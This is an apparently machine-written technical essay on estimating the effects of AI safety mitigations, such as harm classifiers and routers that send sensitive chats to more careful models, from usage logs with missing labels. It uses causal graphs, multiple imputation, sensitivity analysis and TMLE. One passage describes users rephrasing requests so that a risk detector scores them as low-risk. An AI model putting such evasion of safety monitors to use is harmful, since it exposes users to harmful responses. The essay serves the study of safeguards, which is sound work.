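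The review also measured how risky the requests were, not whether the classifiers would have reduced harm. To estimate this, Anthropic would have to grade the models' answers and compare them with answers to similar requests made while blocking was on. Blocking was off across these platforms for the whole period, so the nearest comparison is with contractors' conversations after April 2026, and other things may have changed by then.

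A missing flag is especially dangerous when the log doesn't record R either, because an empty list of flags looks the same whether the classifiers found nothing or recorded nothing. With red-teamers at work on the platforms, a complete absence of flags should have been suspicious. Anthropic concluded from the discovery that other, similar problems were more likely. A developer can prevent this confusion by storing, for every message, whether the classifier ran and which version it was.

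### When keeping a record changes behaviour

Labelling a chat can affect which conversations take place later, because staff who find misuse while labelling may ban the account. Standard m-graphs leave out this effect because they have no arrows from a missingness indicator (here R_Y, which is 0 when the label is present) to the variables.

Suppose 1,000 accounts misuse a model this week, and each will send two more harmful requests next week unless banned. Staff have time to review only 300 accounts, and they ban all 300. The other 700 send 1,400 harmful requests. The total would have been 2,000 if staff had reviewed no accounts and zero if they had reviewed all of them.

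Even if an analyst filled in the missing labels for the 700 accounts perfectly, next week's log would still reflect only 300 bans. In a standard m-graph, making every label present only completes the record, but here it would also have stopped 1,400 requests through additional bans.

The simplest solution is to measure the outcome before any review. For harm that builds up over weeks, the analyst can treat review as a second mitigation and use the formula for successive decisions. This can recover the effects if the log records whatever led staff to review one account and not another, and if similar accounts sometimes went unreviewed. An analyst who does neither may attribute the effect of bans to the classifier that sent the chats to staff.

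Retention terms can create a similar loop. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a specific customer on particular models if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, and it then keeps content that its classifiers flag. Earlier behaviour therefore affects R. OpenAI notifies the customer in writing beforehand, so the customer may tighten its own controls or move sensitive work elsewhere. The new records would then contain fewer dangerous requests than the customer used to send, even if OpenAI's safeguards had not changed.

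## How multiple imputation fills the gaps, and when it misleads

An m-graph can show that an incomplete log determines a mitigation's effect, but the analyst still has to compute that effect. A formula is enough when only one variable is incomplete. Real logs have gaps in several columns, which quickly makes the formulas unwieldy. The usual alternative is multiple imputation, in which the analyst works with several completed copies of the log.

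### Drawing the missing labels

In the first missing-label case, 10% of low-risk chats and 50% of high-risk ones had no label. Of the 2,000 high-risk chats with the mitigation off, 1,000 were labelled, 200 of them harmful. As von Hippel describes the method, each round of imputation first fits a model to the observed values alone and then fills each gap with a random draw from that model. For the missing labels, a round could go like this:

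1. Estimate the harm rate in the labelled chats of each group. For high-risk chats with the mitigation off, it is 20%, with a standard error of about 1.3 points.
2. Draw a plausible rate from that range, say 19.1%, because the true rate is uncertain.
3. Label each unlabelled chat in the group at random, with a 19.1% chance of "harmful".
4. Apply back-door adjustment to all 100,000 chats.

The next round starts with a new draw, perhaps 20.8%.

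The randomness in step 3 is essential because the most likely label for each of these chats is "harmless". Filling every gap with the most likely value would lower the estimated harm rate in this group from 20% to 10%. Across the whole log, the mitigation's estimated effect would shrink from −1.45 to −0.91 percentage points.

### Rubin's rules

Suppose five rounds give effects of −1.35, −1.55, −1.40, −1.53 and −1.42 points. They differ only because the analyst doesn't know the missing values, as van Buuren, in *Multiple imputation in a nutshell*, points out. Rubin's rules, named after the statistician Donald Rubin, turn the five results into one estimate with a standard error. SAS's *The MI Procedure* gives them for m completed datasets with estimates Q₁ to Q_m:

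Q̄ = the average of the estimates
W = the average of their squared standard errors
B = Σ (Q_i − Q̄)² / (m − 1)
T = W + (1 + 1/m) B

W is the within-imputation variance, the uncertainty that would remain if the log were complete. B is the between-imputation variance, which comes from the gaps. The factor 1 + 1/m allows for the small number of rounds. In the example W is 0.0146, so

Q̄ = −1.45
B = (0.10² + 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.08² + 0.03²) / 4 = 0.00745
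T = 0.0146 + 1.2 × 0.00745 = 0.0235

The standard error is the square root of T, or 0.153 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.76 to −1.14. An analyst who treated one completed log as real data would report a standard error of only 0.121. The missing labels account for 38% of the total variance.

The formula derived earlier from the m-graph has a standard error of 0.156, so imputation adds no information here. It becomes useful when several variables have missing values.

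### Chained equations

Suppose some chats lack a risk level, some lack a label and some lack both. To impute the risk level the analyst needs the labels, and to impute the labels the analyst needs the risk level. Chained equations, also called fully conditional specification, get round this by taking the variables in turn:

1. Fill every gap with a random draw from the recorded values of that variable.
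2. Fit a model for the risk level, given the mitigation and the current labels, and redraw the missing risk levels.
3. Fit a model for the label, given the mitigation and the current risk levels, and redraw the missing labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the draws settle down, then keep the result as one completed log.

The whole procedure runs once for each completed log. *Causal Effect Estimation with TMLE* (Wiederkehr, Heumann and Schomaker, 2025), a study of missing data and poor overlap, used ten cycles for each of 100 completed datasets.

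### What the imputation model must contain

Imputed values reflect only the relationships in the analyst's imputation model. If the model for the missing labels includes the risk level but not the mitigation, an unlabelled high-risk chat gets a 12% chance of harm whether the mitigation was on or off. The imputed labels then show no effect, and averaging them with the real ones gives an overall effect of −0.91 points instead of −1.45.

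Leaving the outcome out of the imputation model can be worse. Suppose a storage fault wipes the risk level from a random half of the chats, and the analyst imputes it from the mitigation alone, perhaps because guessing a cause from its effect seems wrong. A chat with the mitigation off then gets a 2.4% chance of being high-risk, even if the response was harmful. The chance should be 33% for a harmful response, because 400 of the 1,210 harmful responses with the mitigation off came from high-risk chats. The imputed risk levels carry no information about harm, so adjusting for them removes no confounding in that half of the log. The analyst would conclude that the mitigation raises harm by 1.03 points.

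The model may also need interactions, terms that let the mitigation's effect differ between groups. Without them, a logistic regression estimates a single factor by which the mitigation multiplies the odds of harm at every risk level. A single factor is nearly right in the example, where the mitigation multiplies the odds by 0.50 in low-risk chats and 0.44 in high-risk ones. It would be badly wrong for a mitigation that helped only in high-risk chats, because the imputed labels would understate the benefit there and show a false benefit in low-risk chats.

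Statisticians call an imputation model compatible with the analysis if a single joint distribution of all the variables implies both. One way to achieve this is to build the analyst's outcome model into the imputation. For a missing risk level x, the draws come from

P(x | y, a) ∝ P(y | x, a) P(x | a)

For a harmful response with the mitigation off, the right-hand side is 20% × 2.4% for high risk and 1% × 97.6% for low risk. The high-risk share of their sum is the correct 33%. This method is called substantive-model-compatible imputation. The same principle applies to other formulas. For the front-door formula that Karvanen used, the imputation model has to include the mediator.

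### How much bias remains in simulations

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues worked out when effects are recoverable in ten typical m-graphs and also tested imputation on simulated data. They modeled the simulations on an Australian study of cannabis use among teenage girls and their mental health as young adults. Values were missing for 20% of treatments, 20% of outcomes and 15% of each of two confounders, which left about 55% of records complete. For each scenario, they generated 2,000 datasets with a true effect of 0.3 and compared complete-case analysis with six versions of multiple imputation. They estimated the effect by g-computation, which is back-door adjustment with a regression model in place of a table of rates.

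The table gives the bias as a percentage of the true effect when half of the people had the treatment. It leaves out the hardest scenario, in which the treatment interacts strongly with an incomplete confounder.

| What affects missingness | Complete cases | Multiple imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the outcome nor a variable's own value | Under 8% | Under 8% |
| The outcome affects gaps in other variables | Over 62% | Under 15% |
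| Treatment and confounders affect their own gaps; the outcome affects none | Under 14% | Under 14% |
| Treatment and confounders affect their own gaps; the outcome affects those gaps too | Over 22% | Over 15% |
| The outcome affects its own gaps | Over 32% | Over 32% |

The second row is the best argument for imputation, because complete-case analysis fails there and imputation mostly succeeds. The result in the third row is more surprising, because the effect is not recoverable in those graphs. But a method that fails for some of the distributions a graph allows can still do well on the ones used in a particular simulation.

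About 95% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect when bias was small, as they should, but fewer did when it was large. The compatible versions of imputation did best in the hardest scenario. In one of the graphs in the third row, substantive-model-compatible imputation kept the bias under 4%, while the other methods had biases of 9–34%.

Results were generally worse when only 10% of people had the treatment, which is closer to a mitigation that acts on a minority of chats. For the graph in the second row, imputation was then biased by 18% to 99% in several scenarios. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause was that, by chance, too few people of some kinds had the treatment. Their datasets had at most 2,700 records, so this may be less of a problem in a large usage log. They also made only five imputations per dataset, and their outcome was a continuous score, not a rare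 event.

### Extra variables that help to fill the gaps

A log usually contains variables that the effect formula doesn't use but that help to predict missing values. Statisticians call these auxiliary variables. Some of them are necessary. Suppose the mitigation makes chats longer, longer chats have more chances to go wrong, and graders skip long chats. Length L then affects both the label and whether the label is missing, so the analyst has to take it into account. But L is also a mediator, and adjusting for it would remove part of the mitigation's effect. The correct formula uses it to work out the missing labels and then averages over it:

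P(y | do(a)) = Σ_x Σ_l P(y* | x, a, l, R_Y=0) P(l | x, a) P(x)

Imputation does the same thing more conveniently. The analyst includes length in the model for the missing labels and leaves it out of the model for the effect.

Zhang, Dashti and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of auxiliary variables in multiple imputation*, tested this on simulated data, again with 2,000 datasets per scenario. In the first set of tests, only one variable had gaps, with 35% of its values missing, and the auxiliary variable had strong effects. When the outcome was incomplete and the auxiliary variable was a mediator, adjusting for the mediator in the complete cases gave a bias of more than 20%, while every imputation method that used the mediator kept the bias under 10%. When the treatment was incomplete and affected its own missingness, and the auxiliary variable was not a mediator, nearly all the imputation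 methods were biased, but adjusting for the auxiliary variable in the complete cases worked.

The second set of tests had gaps in the treatment, outcome and confounders, with more realistic associations. Adjusting for the mediator in the complete cases now gave an estimate that was off by more than 50%. Two methods with auxiliary variables were consistently close to the truth: substantive-model-compatible imputation with the non-mediating variable in its outcome model, and imputation with decision trees, which can find interactions that the analyst hasn't specified. A substantive-model-compatible method without auxiliary variables was also consistently close, which suggests that the auxiliary variables' effects in these tests were too weak for omitting them to matter much.

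To measure coverage separately from bias, the researchers counted how often an interval contained the average estimate instead of the true effect. By that measure, the compatible methods' intervals were slightly too narrow and the trees' intervals were sometimes too wide. Ordinary regression imputation was biased in several of the graphs even with the right auxiliary variables.

### When the gap itself influences the mitigation

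*To Impute or not to Impute?* (Berrevoets, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) argues that some missing values should not be imputed. In its example, a doctor lacks a test result and chooses a safer treatment for that reason. Because the missing result influenced the treatment, the analyst also has to adjust for whether the result was missing, and imputing it removes that information.

Other gaps result from the treatment. For example, surgeons order scans before a knee operation, while patients who get painkillers often have none. Whether a scan is on record then depends on both the treatment and the patient's condition, which makes the incomplete record a collider. Adjusting for it without filling the gaps creates a false association, so the analyst should impute them. In what Berrevoets and colleagues call selective imputation, the analyst fills the gaps that the treatment caused and keeps those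 that influenced the treatment as a separate category.

In tests on simulated datasets of 10,000 records with 20 variables and 30% of values missing, selective imputation had a mean squared error 35–58% lower than imputing everything, across three estimators. Imputing nothing was also worse than selective imputation, and imputing only the wrong variables was worse still. These datasets followed the missingness pattern that the argument assumes, so the results show the benefit of selective imputation when that assumption holds.

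Whether to impute a router's missing risk score depends on when the score went missing. If it was unavailable when the message arrived, "no score" was one of the router's inputs, and the analyst should adjust for it as a separate category. If the router always leaves the mitigation off without a score, that category has no overlap, and the analyst can't estimate the effect for those chats from the log. If the router had the score and a storage fault erased it afterwards, the router's decision still depended on the true value, so the analyst should impute it.

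Wiederkehr and colleagues found that treating missing confounder values as a separate category gave biased results in most of their simulations, even when values were missing completely at random. In those simulations, the gaps arose from data collection and did not influence the treatment.

Two assumptions of Berrevoets and colleagues' pattern can fail in usage logs, although they present it as covering every realistic case. The first is that the outcome can't cause missingness because it comes last, but a user can delete a chat after reading a harmful response. The second is that missingness has no direct effect on the outcome, but it does have one if the careful model itself uses the risk score to decide how to answer.

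### Why imputation repeats the error in deleted chats

In the deletion example, users' deletions lowered the observed harm rate among high-risk chats with the mitigation off from 20% to 11.1%. All 200 deleted chats were harmful, but an imputation model fitted to the remaining chats would label only about 22 of the deleted ones as harmful.

After imputation, the estimated effect is still −0.11 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.32 to 0.10. The true effect, −1.45 points, is far outside that interval. More rounds of imputation would not help, because the imputation model gives the deleted chats the wrong harm rate every time. Rubin's rules measure the uncertainty about the missing values under that model, so the interval does not account for this error.

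### Testing how different the missing values would have to be

Delta adjustment adds that possible difference to the model. For the harm label, the analyst fits the usual logistic regression to the labelled chats and then adds a fixed shift, δ, before imputing:

log-odds of harm = β₀ + β₁X + β₂A + β₃XA + δR_Y

R_Y is 1 for a missing label, so the odds of harm in unlabelled chats are e^δ times the odds in labelled chats of the same kind. The log contains no information about δ. The analyst tries a range of values and reports the effect for each. In the deletion example, only chats with the mitigation off have missing labels, and the results are:

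| Odds of harm in deleted chats, relative to similar labelled ones | High-risk deleted chats harmful | Low-risk deleted chats harmful | Estimated effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 11% | 0.5% | −0.11 |
| 5 times | 38% | 2.5% | −0.40 |
| 10 times | 56% | 4.8% | −0.58 |
| 100 times | 93% | 34% | −1.08 |
| All deleted chats harmful | 100% | 100% | −1.45 |

The conclusion changes early in this range. If the odds were about 2.5 times higher in deleted chats, the 95% interval would no longer include zero. In a tipping-point analysis, the analyst finds the value at which the conclusion changes, then judges whether it is plausible. If people delete chats because of alarming answers, the odds in deleted chats could easily be more than 2.5 times higher, so it would be unsafe to report that the mitigation does nothing.

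In *Analyses of Sensitivity to the Missing-at-Random Assumption Using Multiple Imputation*, Leacy, Floyd and colleagues (2017) tested a range of assumptions about missing data in a Zambian health survey. HIV test results were missing for 31.8% of participants, often because they declined the test. Standard imputation put HIV prevalence at 18.1%. Assuming the odds of infection were five times higher among everyone without a result raised the estimate to 24.9%. Counting all the missing results as negative gave 11.7%, and counting them all as positive gave 43.5%, a range too wide to be much use.

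Leacy and colleagues narrowed the range with outside evidence. In repeated testing rounds in Malawi, other researchers had recorded how often people refused a test after an earlier positive or negative result. Leacy and colleagues also let δ vary with people's self-reported HIV status. Nearly everyone who reported being HIV-positive and took the test was positive, so that group needed no shift. When they applied a fivefold shift only to people who reported a negative result or refused to disclose their result, the estimated prevalence was 21.3%.

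A developer could get similar evidence by grading a random sample of responses before users can delete them. Expert opinion is a weaker substitute. *Assumptions and analysis planning in studies with missing data in multiple variables* uses the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of experts' answers as three values of δ. For a missing risk level, *Population‐calibrated multiple imputation for a binary/categorical covariate in categorical regression models* instead sets δ so that the completed data match known population figures. A running count of chats at each risk level would supply those figures.

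Even with the right δ, the rest of the imputation model has to be compatible with the analysis. Zhang, Dashti and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity analysis methods for outcome missingness using substantive-model-compatible multiple imputation*, simulated an outcome that affected its own missingness, with a true effect of 0.3 and a strong interaction between treatment and confounder. Their compatible method estimated the effect as 0.15 with δ set to zero, about 0.3 with the correct δ and 0.43 with twice the correct value. A version that ignored the interaction when imputing the treatment and confounders estimated 0.21 with the correct δ, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 87% of the time. Ignoring the interaction mattered less with a yes-or-no outcome and a true effect of 12 percentage points, where the estimate was 10.8 points and coverage stayed near 95%.

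### Rare harms and free text

The outcomes in these simulations were far more common than the harms developers worry about most. At a harm rate of 0.05%, 10,000 labelled chats contain about five harmful ones, too few to estimate a model with several interaction terms. Imputing labels for another million chats doesn't help, because the imputed labels are based on the same five harmful chats.

Some groups will have no harmful chats among those labelled. If 4,000 chats with the mitigation on have labels and none is harmful, a simple model estimates the rate as zero and fills every gap with "harmless". Every completed log then has the same rate for that group, so the between-imputation variance is zero, although the true rate could be as high as 0.075%. Decision trees have the same problem in any branch without a harmful case.

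A Bayesian model avoids the false certainty by starting from a prior, a distribution of rates considered plausible before seeing the data. But the prior then strongly influences the result. For these 4,000 chats, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an average imputed rate of 0.025%, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives half that. The estimated percentage reduction from a mitigation could depend more on the choice of prior than on the log.

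The analyst rarely needs to impute the text of a deleted chat, because the formulas use only the risk level, the mitigation and the harm label. When the text survives and only the human label is missing, an automated grader can assess the text, and its verdict becomes an auxiliary variable. The analyst imputes the missing human label from the verdict, the risk level and the mitigation, using the chats that people did label to learn how often the grader is wrong.

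This model needs an interaction between the verdict and the mitigation. Leaving it out amounts to assuming that the grader is equally accurate with and without the mitigation, and that assumption made Fiedler's comparison of two language models worse. Humans must also label some unflagged chats.

### Weighting and doubly robust estimates

An analyst can drop the incomplete records instead of filling their gaps, and give more weight to the complete records that resemble them. In the first missing-label case, each labelled low-risk chat counts 1/0.9 = 1.11 times and each labelled high-risk chat counts 1/0.5 = 2 times. Back-door adjustment on the weighted chats gives the correct 1.45% and 2.9%.

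Weighting is an alternative to imputation that relies on a good model of why values are missing instead of a good model of the values themselves. If the developer picks chats to label at random, at rates it sets itself, it knows the weights exactly. But if the rates are low, a single harmful chat can dominate an estimate, since a chat labelled at a rate of 1 in 500 counts 500 times. Weighting can't correct for deleted chats either, because the developer can't tell from the log how likely users were to delete harmful ones.

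Doubly robust estimators combine both kinds of model and remain consistent if either one is right. A common one is targeted maximum likelihood estimation (TMLE), which predicts each person's outcome with and without the treatment, then corrects the predictions using the probability of treatment. *Estimating Average Causal Effects with Incomplete Exposure and Confounders* (2025) extended TMLE to data with missing treatments and confounders. In simulations, the extended versions gave valid results under certain MNAR assumptions, even when the outcome model was wrong or when the treatment and missingness models were wrong. Multiple imputation followed by ordinary TMLE was valid for MAR data but could be biased otherwise.

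Wiederkehr and colleagues compared the approaches as overlap got worse, using 1,000 simulated datasets of 2,000 records for each scenario, with half of the records incomplete. One method dropped records missing a treatment or confounder value, then used TMLE with a model of why outcomes were missing. Its bias stayed below 10% where the effect was recoverable and overlap was good, but reached 24% when about 30% of records had almost no chance of getting one of the two treatments. Imputation by regression usually did worse as overlap declined, probably because it had to extrapolate to kinds of people who were rare in the data.

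However, the TMLE intervals contained the true effect too rarely, especially with poor overlap. Imputation with decision trees gave intervals with coverage closer to 95%, partly because the method tends to overestimate standard errors. Wiederkehr and colleagues recommend TMLE with the missing-outcome model to minimise bias and tree-based imputation for accurate intervals. A router that sends nearly all high-risk chats to the careful model creates the kind of poor overlap they studied, so it makes sense for a developer to run both methods and investigate any large difference.

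## The whole procedure, tested on simulated data and tried on a mitigation

In 2014 Karvanen combined causal graphs, do-calculus and multiple imputation into one procedure and ran it from start to finish on simulated data. He wrote for statisticians who hesitated to draw causal conclusions from observational data, and argued that they already had the tools.

### Karvanen's seven steps

1. Draw the causal graph.
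2. Extend it to show how the data were collected and why some are missing.
3. Check that the effect is identified.
4. Use do-calculus to express the effect in terms of distributions in the data.
5. Fill the gaps by multiple imputation.
6. Fit flexible models to the distributions that the formula needs.
7. Combine the fitted models to predict the effect, and average the results over the imputed datasets.

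The procedure assumes that the analyst knows the graph, so Karvanen calls the first step easy. The analyst only has to know which variables affect which, and can leave the size and shape of each effect to step 6.

For step 2, Karvanen used a type of diagram he had developed earlier in *Study design in causal models* (2012). It adds the selection of people into a study and the reasons for missing data to the causal graph. The diagram arranges the variables by causal order in one direction and by time of observation in the other.

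### A simulation with a known answer

Karvanen's letters differ from those used so far. In his simulation X is the cause, Z is the mediator, Y is the outcome and U is a hidden confounder. The graph is the front-door graph, X → Z → Y with U → X and U → Y, and the equations are

U ~ N(0, 1)
X = X′ + U, with X′ uniform between −2 and 2
Z = 4φ(X) + ε, with ε ~ N(0, 0.1²)
Y = φ(Z − 0.5) + 0.3Z − 0.1U

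φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution, so Z is about 1.6 when X is 0 and falls towards zero as X moves away from 0 in either direction.

Karvanen wrote the equations, so he knew the true effect. Setting X to 0 gives an average Y of about 0.70, and setting it to −2 or 2 gives about 0.45. The raw data are misleading because U raises X and lowers Y. Average Y is about 0.53 in records with X near −2 and about 0.37 in those with X near 2, so setting X to 2 appears to give a lower Y than setting it to −2.

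He generated 20,000 records and then removed some of the values. X was missing in 6% of cases, Z in 26%, and both in 1.5%. Y was always present, and it determined the chance that each of the others was recorded:

P(X recorded | Y=y) = Φ(2 − y)
P(Z recorded | Y=y) = Φ(4y − 1)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When Y is 0.2, for example, Z is missing 58% of the time and X 4% of the time. When Y is 0.7, the figures are 4% and 10%. Since a fully recorded variable accounts for all the gaps, the data are MAR and standard imputation is appropriate.

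The front-door formula gives the effect without any record of U. To compute it, Karvanen fitted generalised additive models, which add together a smooth curve for each predictor. One predicted Z from X, and the other predicted Y from X and Z. For any chosen value x, he drew a Z for every record from the first model, as if X had been x. He then used the second model to predict Y from that Z and the record's own X, and averaged the predictions:

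average Y under do(X=x) ≈ (1/n) Σ_i Ê(Y | X=x_i, Z=z̃_i)

where x_i is the record's own value and z̃_i is the drawn one. He repeated this for ten imputed datasets.

For x between −2 and 2, the results showed no significant bias in the average Y or the spread of its values. Complete-case analysis overestimated the average throughout. It drops about 30% of the records, mostly ones missing Z, which was missing mainly when Y was low.

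### Why the default imputation failed

Karvanen's first attempt at step 5 didn't work. He used the R package mice, whose default method is predictive mean matching. This method predicts each missing value with a linear regression, looks for records that have the value present and similar predictions, and copies the value from one of them.

The trouble was that most values of Z are compatible with two very different values of X. If Z is 0.97, X is probably close to either 1 or −1. X averages about 0 across such records, as it does at other values of Z, so a linear regression can barely predict X from Z. The method could then fill in a missing X as 0 when Z is 0.97, even though an X of 0 goes with a Z of about 1.6.

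To fix this, Karvanen imputed the size of X and its sign separately. The size has only one likely value for each Z, about 1 in the example. Y gives some information about the sign, because U raises X and lowers Y. He also replaced the linear regressions with generalised additive models, then compared the imputed values with the observed ones on a plot.

A routing log could have the same problem. Short answers are common after trivial questions and after dangerous requests that the model refuses. If the risk score is missing and the answer is short, the true score may well be very low or very high, but a linear model would predict something in between.

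### Limits of the simulation

The simulated data came from the same graph that the analysis assumed, so the simulation could not test what happens when an analyst draws the wrong graph. If U had also affected Z, the front-door formula would have given a biased answer, and none of the seven steps would have revealed the bias.

Karvanen also reports results for only one simulated dataset. It has 20,000 records, which he considered enough to make chance variation unimportant. But the paper gives no confidence intervals, and one dataset cannot show how often a 95% interval would contain the true effect. Zhang and colleagues measured this coverage in their repeated simulations, but they used back-door adjustment and gave every method the correct outcome model.

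The equations also suited the models. To find the effect of setting X to 0, the formula needs the average Y for records with Z near 1.6 at every value of X. But when X is 2, Z is about 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the data contain no records with that X and Z near 1.6, and the models had to extrapolate. They could do this well because the expected Y in Karvanen's equations is a curve in Z plus a curve in X. If the effect of Z had depended on X, an additive model could have been badly wrong in the region without data. Karvanen states that the approach requires reliable interpolation or extrapolation.

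Finally, the outcome had no missing values, whereas in usage logs the harm label often has the most gaps. Tikka and colleagues later used do-search on a harder version of the front-door problem, in which the outcome affects whether a case enters the study and X and Z are sometimes missing. Do-search found a formula, but as in the simpler case-control study, it requires the overall frequency of the outcome from another source.

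### Related studies of AI systems

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied the whole procedure to an AI safety mitigation. Three papers from 2026 cover related topics.

*Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) studies AI agents using a cohort design, a method from epidemiology in which researchers follow a group over time. It uses logistic regression to relate the agents' behaviour to later safety failures, adjusting for the underlying model, the task and how many commands the agent had already issued. It then estimates the share of failures that changing the behaviour could prevent. According to the paper, unmeasured confounding could explain the associations, and the data alone cannot rule this out. Its data had no missing task records, and it did not evaluate a mitigation.

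*CIVeX* (2026) applies the identification step to individual actions by AI agents. Before an agent acts, the system checks whether the action's effect is identified, then allows the action, rejects it, calls for a limited experiment or abstains. The tests used synthetic causal models, and the paper leaves a study of real production logs to future work.

*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) instead uses the randomness in AI systems. Many of them choose their output partly at random, so the developer can log both the output a user saw and an alternative the system could have shown, with the relative probability of each. The paper proves that such records identify certain average effects even when hidden confounders influence both users' preferences and the options. This approach could suit mitigations that change the content of responses, but it is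 less useful for a router that follows a fixed rule, because its choice of model involves no randomness.

### Routing sensitive chats, step by step

ChatGPT's safety router is a good case for trying the procedure on paper. A is again the mitigation, so A=1 means the router sent a message to a more careful model. The table lists what OpenAI, or any developer with a similar router, would have at each step.

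| Step | Known or easily obtained | Assumed or lacking |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Causal graph | The router's inputs and its rule | Whether anything else affects both routing and harm |
| 2. Missing data | Retention rules and labelling rates | Why users delete chats or opt out |
| 3. Identification | An answer from software for the assumed graph | Overlap |
| 4. Formula | Also from software | Stored values of every variable in the formula |
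| 5. Imputation | Labels and scores for part of the log | How deleted chats differ from similar ones that remain |
| 6. Models | How well they fit the recorded data | Enough harmful responses in every group |
| 7. Estimate | The arithmetic | Whether the effect will be the same for later models |

Before drawing the graph, the analyst has to decide what A=1 means, because the mitigation changed within weeks. When OpenAI announced the router on 2 September 2025, it planned to use a reasoning model, such as GPT-5 Thinking, as the careful model. Testing had begun by 28 September, the date of the statement that Willison reproduced. On 3 October, according to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI began sending sensitive messages to a retrained GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting. By then, OpenAI considered GPT-5 Instant as good as GPT-5 Thinking on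 such messages.

The first version of the router therefore lasted about a month at most. After the change, routing made no difference for someone who had already picked GPT-5 Instant, since the same model would have answered anyway. The overall effect depended on how many people were using other models, such as GPT-4o. An analyst who pooled September and October would get an average of the effects of two mitigations, weighted by how many messages each one handled.

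Later logs have the same problem. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that in December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its free plan and cheaper Go plan to reasoning models. The announcement concerned complicated questions, so the analyst would have to ask OpenAI's engineers whether the routing of sensitive ones also changed. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. It released GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March and updated it on 16 March, so an analyst who insisted on a fixed version of that model would have had 13 days of data.

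A developer knows more about the arrows into A than an outside researcher could, because it built the router. But the list of inputs can be long. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the classifiers for that model check everything it reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier chats. Anthropic is also adding signals of how much it trusts an account. The log would have to store all these inputs.

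The two companies' routers also require different units of analysis. ChatGPT's router chooses a model for each message and switches only temporarily. An analyst could avoid the complications of repeated decisions by studying only the first message showing signs of distress in each chat. When Claude switches models, the chat stays with the less capable one unless the user changes it back, so the natural unit is everything after the first switch.

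In step 2 the analyst adds the missingness indicators to the graph, along with the selection of chats into the log. Ordering variables by time of observation, as Karvanen does, helps the analyst distinguish a risk score that was unavailable when the router made its decision from one that a storage fault erased later. The developer can draw many of these arrows from its own records, including its retention rules and the rates at which it sampled chats for labelling. But it has to guess whether people delete chats because of the answers they got. If they do, the data are MNAR, and Karvanen notes that such data require outside information.

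Steps 3 and 4 need little human work once the graph exists. In simulations without missing data, do-search settled problems with ten variables in under two minutes on average, but missing data make the search slower. For the router, it will probably return back-door adjustment for the router's inputs, or the front-door formula if the conditions for that formula hold and the log records the flag and the answering model separately. The software doesn't check overlap, so it would return the back-door formula even for a router with a fixed threshold.

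For step 5, the analyst can impute missing labels from A, the router's inputs and an automated grader's verdicts. Deleted chats also need a sensitivity analysis.

Step 6 may have too little data. At the rate OpenAI estimated in 2025, a million ChatGPT messages would include about 500 with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose the router catches 400 of these and misses 100, and harmful responses occur in 10% of the first group and 20% of the second. Even with every label present and no confounding, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction would run from about 2 to 18 percentage points. If half the labels were missing, it would run from about −2 to 22, so the analyst could not rule out that the router had no effect.

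Karvanen's procedure also assumes a simple random sample, but a log often contains several messages from the same person. If the 500 messages came from 100 people who sent five each, the router treated all of a person's messages alike, and each person's outcomes had a correlation of 0.3 with each other, the interval would be almost 50% wider and would include zero even with every label present. In logs from May 2026 onwards, OpenAI's safety summaries link a user's chats more directly, so the analyst would have to treat each user's whole history as one unit.

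In step 7, the analyst applies the formula to each completed log and pools the results with Rubin's rules. The estimate describes the models and users in the usage log, so a developer that has since replaced either model needs a further assumption to apply the estimate to its current product.

### Routine steps and risky ones

Software handles steps 3 and 4, and step 7 is a calculation. Steps 5 and 6 take more skill, but an analyst can detect many of the mistakes made in them. Karvanen could compare imputed values with observed ones, and an analyst can test a fitted model on records that weren't used to fit it. Sparse data lead to wide intervals, at least when the models account for the sparsity.

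Most of the risk of error is in the first two steps, because a wrong graph can fit the data perfectly and produce a precise but wrong estimate. More data would make that estimate more precise without correcting it. In the invented log of 100,000 chats, the mitigation reduces harm by 1.45 percentage points. An analyst who leaves the risk level out of the graph finds an increase of 3.51 points. One who includes it but wrongly assumes that users delete chats regardless of the response finds a reduction of only 0.11 points.

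Real studies can easily fall into the difficult cases. After their 2023 simulations, Zhang and colleagues analysed data on 961 girls from the Australian study on which they had modelled the simulations. They drew the missingness graph from their knowledge of the subject, and the closest match among their ten standard graphs was one in which the treatment, the confounders and the outcome all affect their own missingness. The effect is not recoverable in that graph, and every method they had tested on it was heavily biased. They recommended a sensitivity analysis with outside information, and said their estimates would deserve more confidence if some of the arrows were in fact absent.

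A developer has an advantage over those researchers because it wrote the rule that decides A. It can look up the arrows into A instead of guessing them, and it can start storing any input that the log lacks, but it doesn't control why users delete their chats.

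## When the causal graph is uncertain

Most of the arrows that a developer can't look up concern what people intend, how they react to a block, and which chats they delete. Two sensible analysts may therefore draw different graphs for the same log.

### Where the doubts come from

Developers often release several changes at once, as OpenAI did in October 2025. If every chat with a new model also had break reminders, analysts can't separate the two effects using that log, whichever causal graph they assume. At best, they can estimate the combined effect.

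Intent can still confound an estimate when the log stores everything the router reads. Storing it all removes this confounding in principle, but an analyst can't adjust for raw text and has to turn it into numbers first. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, point out that this step almost inevitably loses information, and that some relevant facts, such as who wrote the text, may not be in it. If a router reacts to sarcasm, sarcastic requests tend to get worse answers, and the analyst's numbers don't capture sarcasm, then sarcasm is still a confounder.

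Users also adapt to a mitigation. Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, note that the final effect of a software update depends on how people interact with the product. In the invented log of 100,000 chats, suppose people learn to phrase 2,000 of the 10,000 high-risk requests so that the detector scores them as low-risk. The harm rate without the mitigation then rises from 1% to 1.4% in the low-risk group, although the requests themselves are no more dangerous than before. We now have to add an arrow to the graph from this month's mitigation to next month's recorded risk level, and chats with the same recorded risk can differ in actual risk.

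### When blocked users come back

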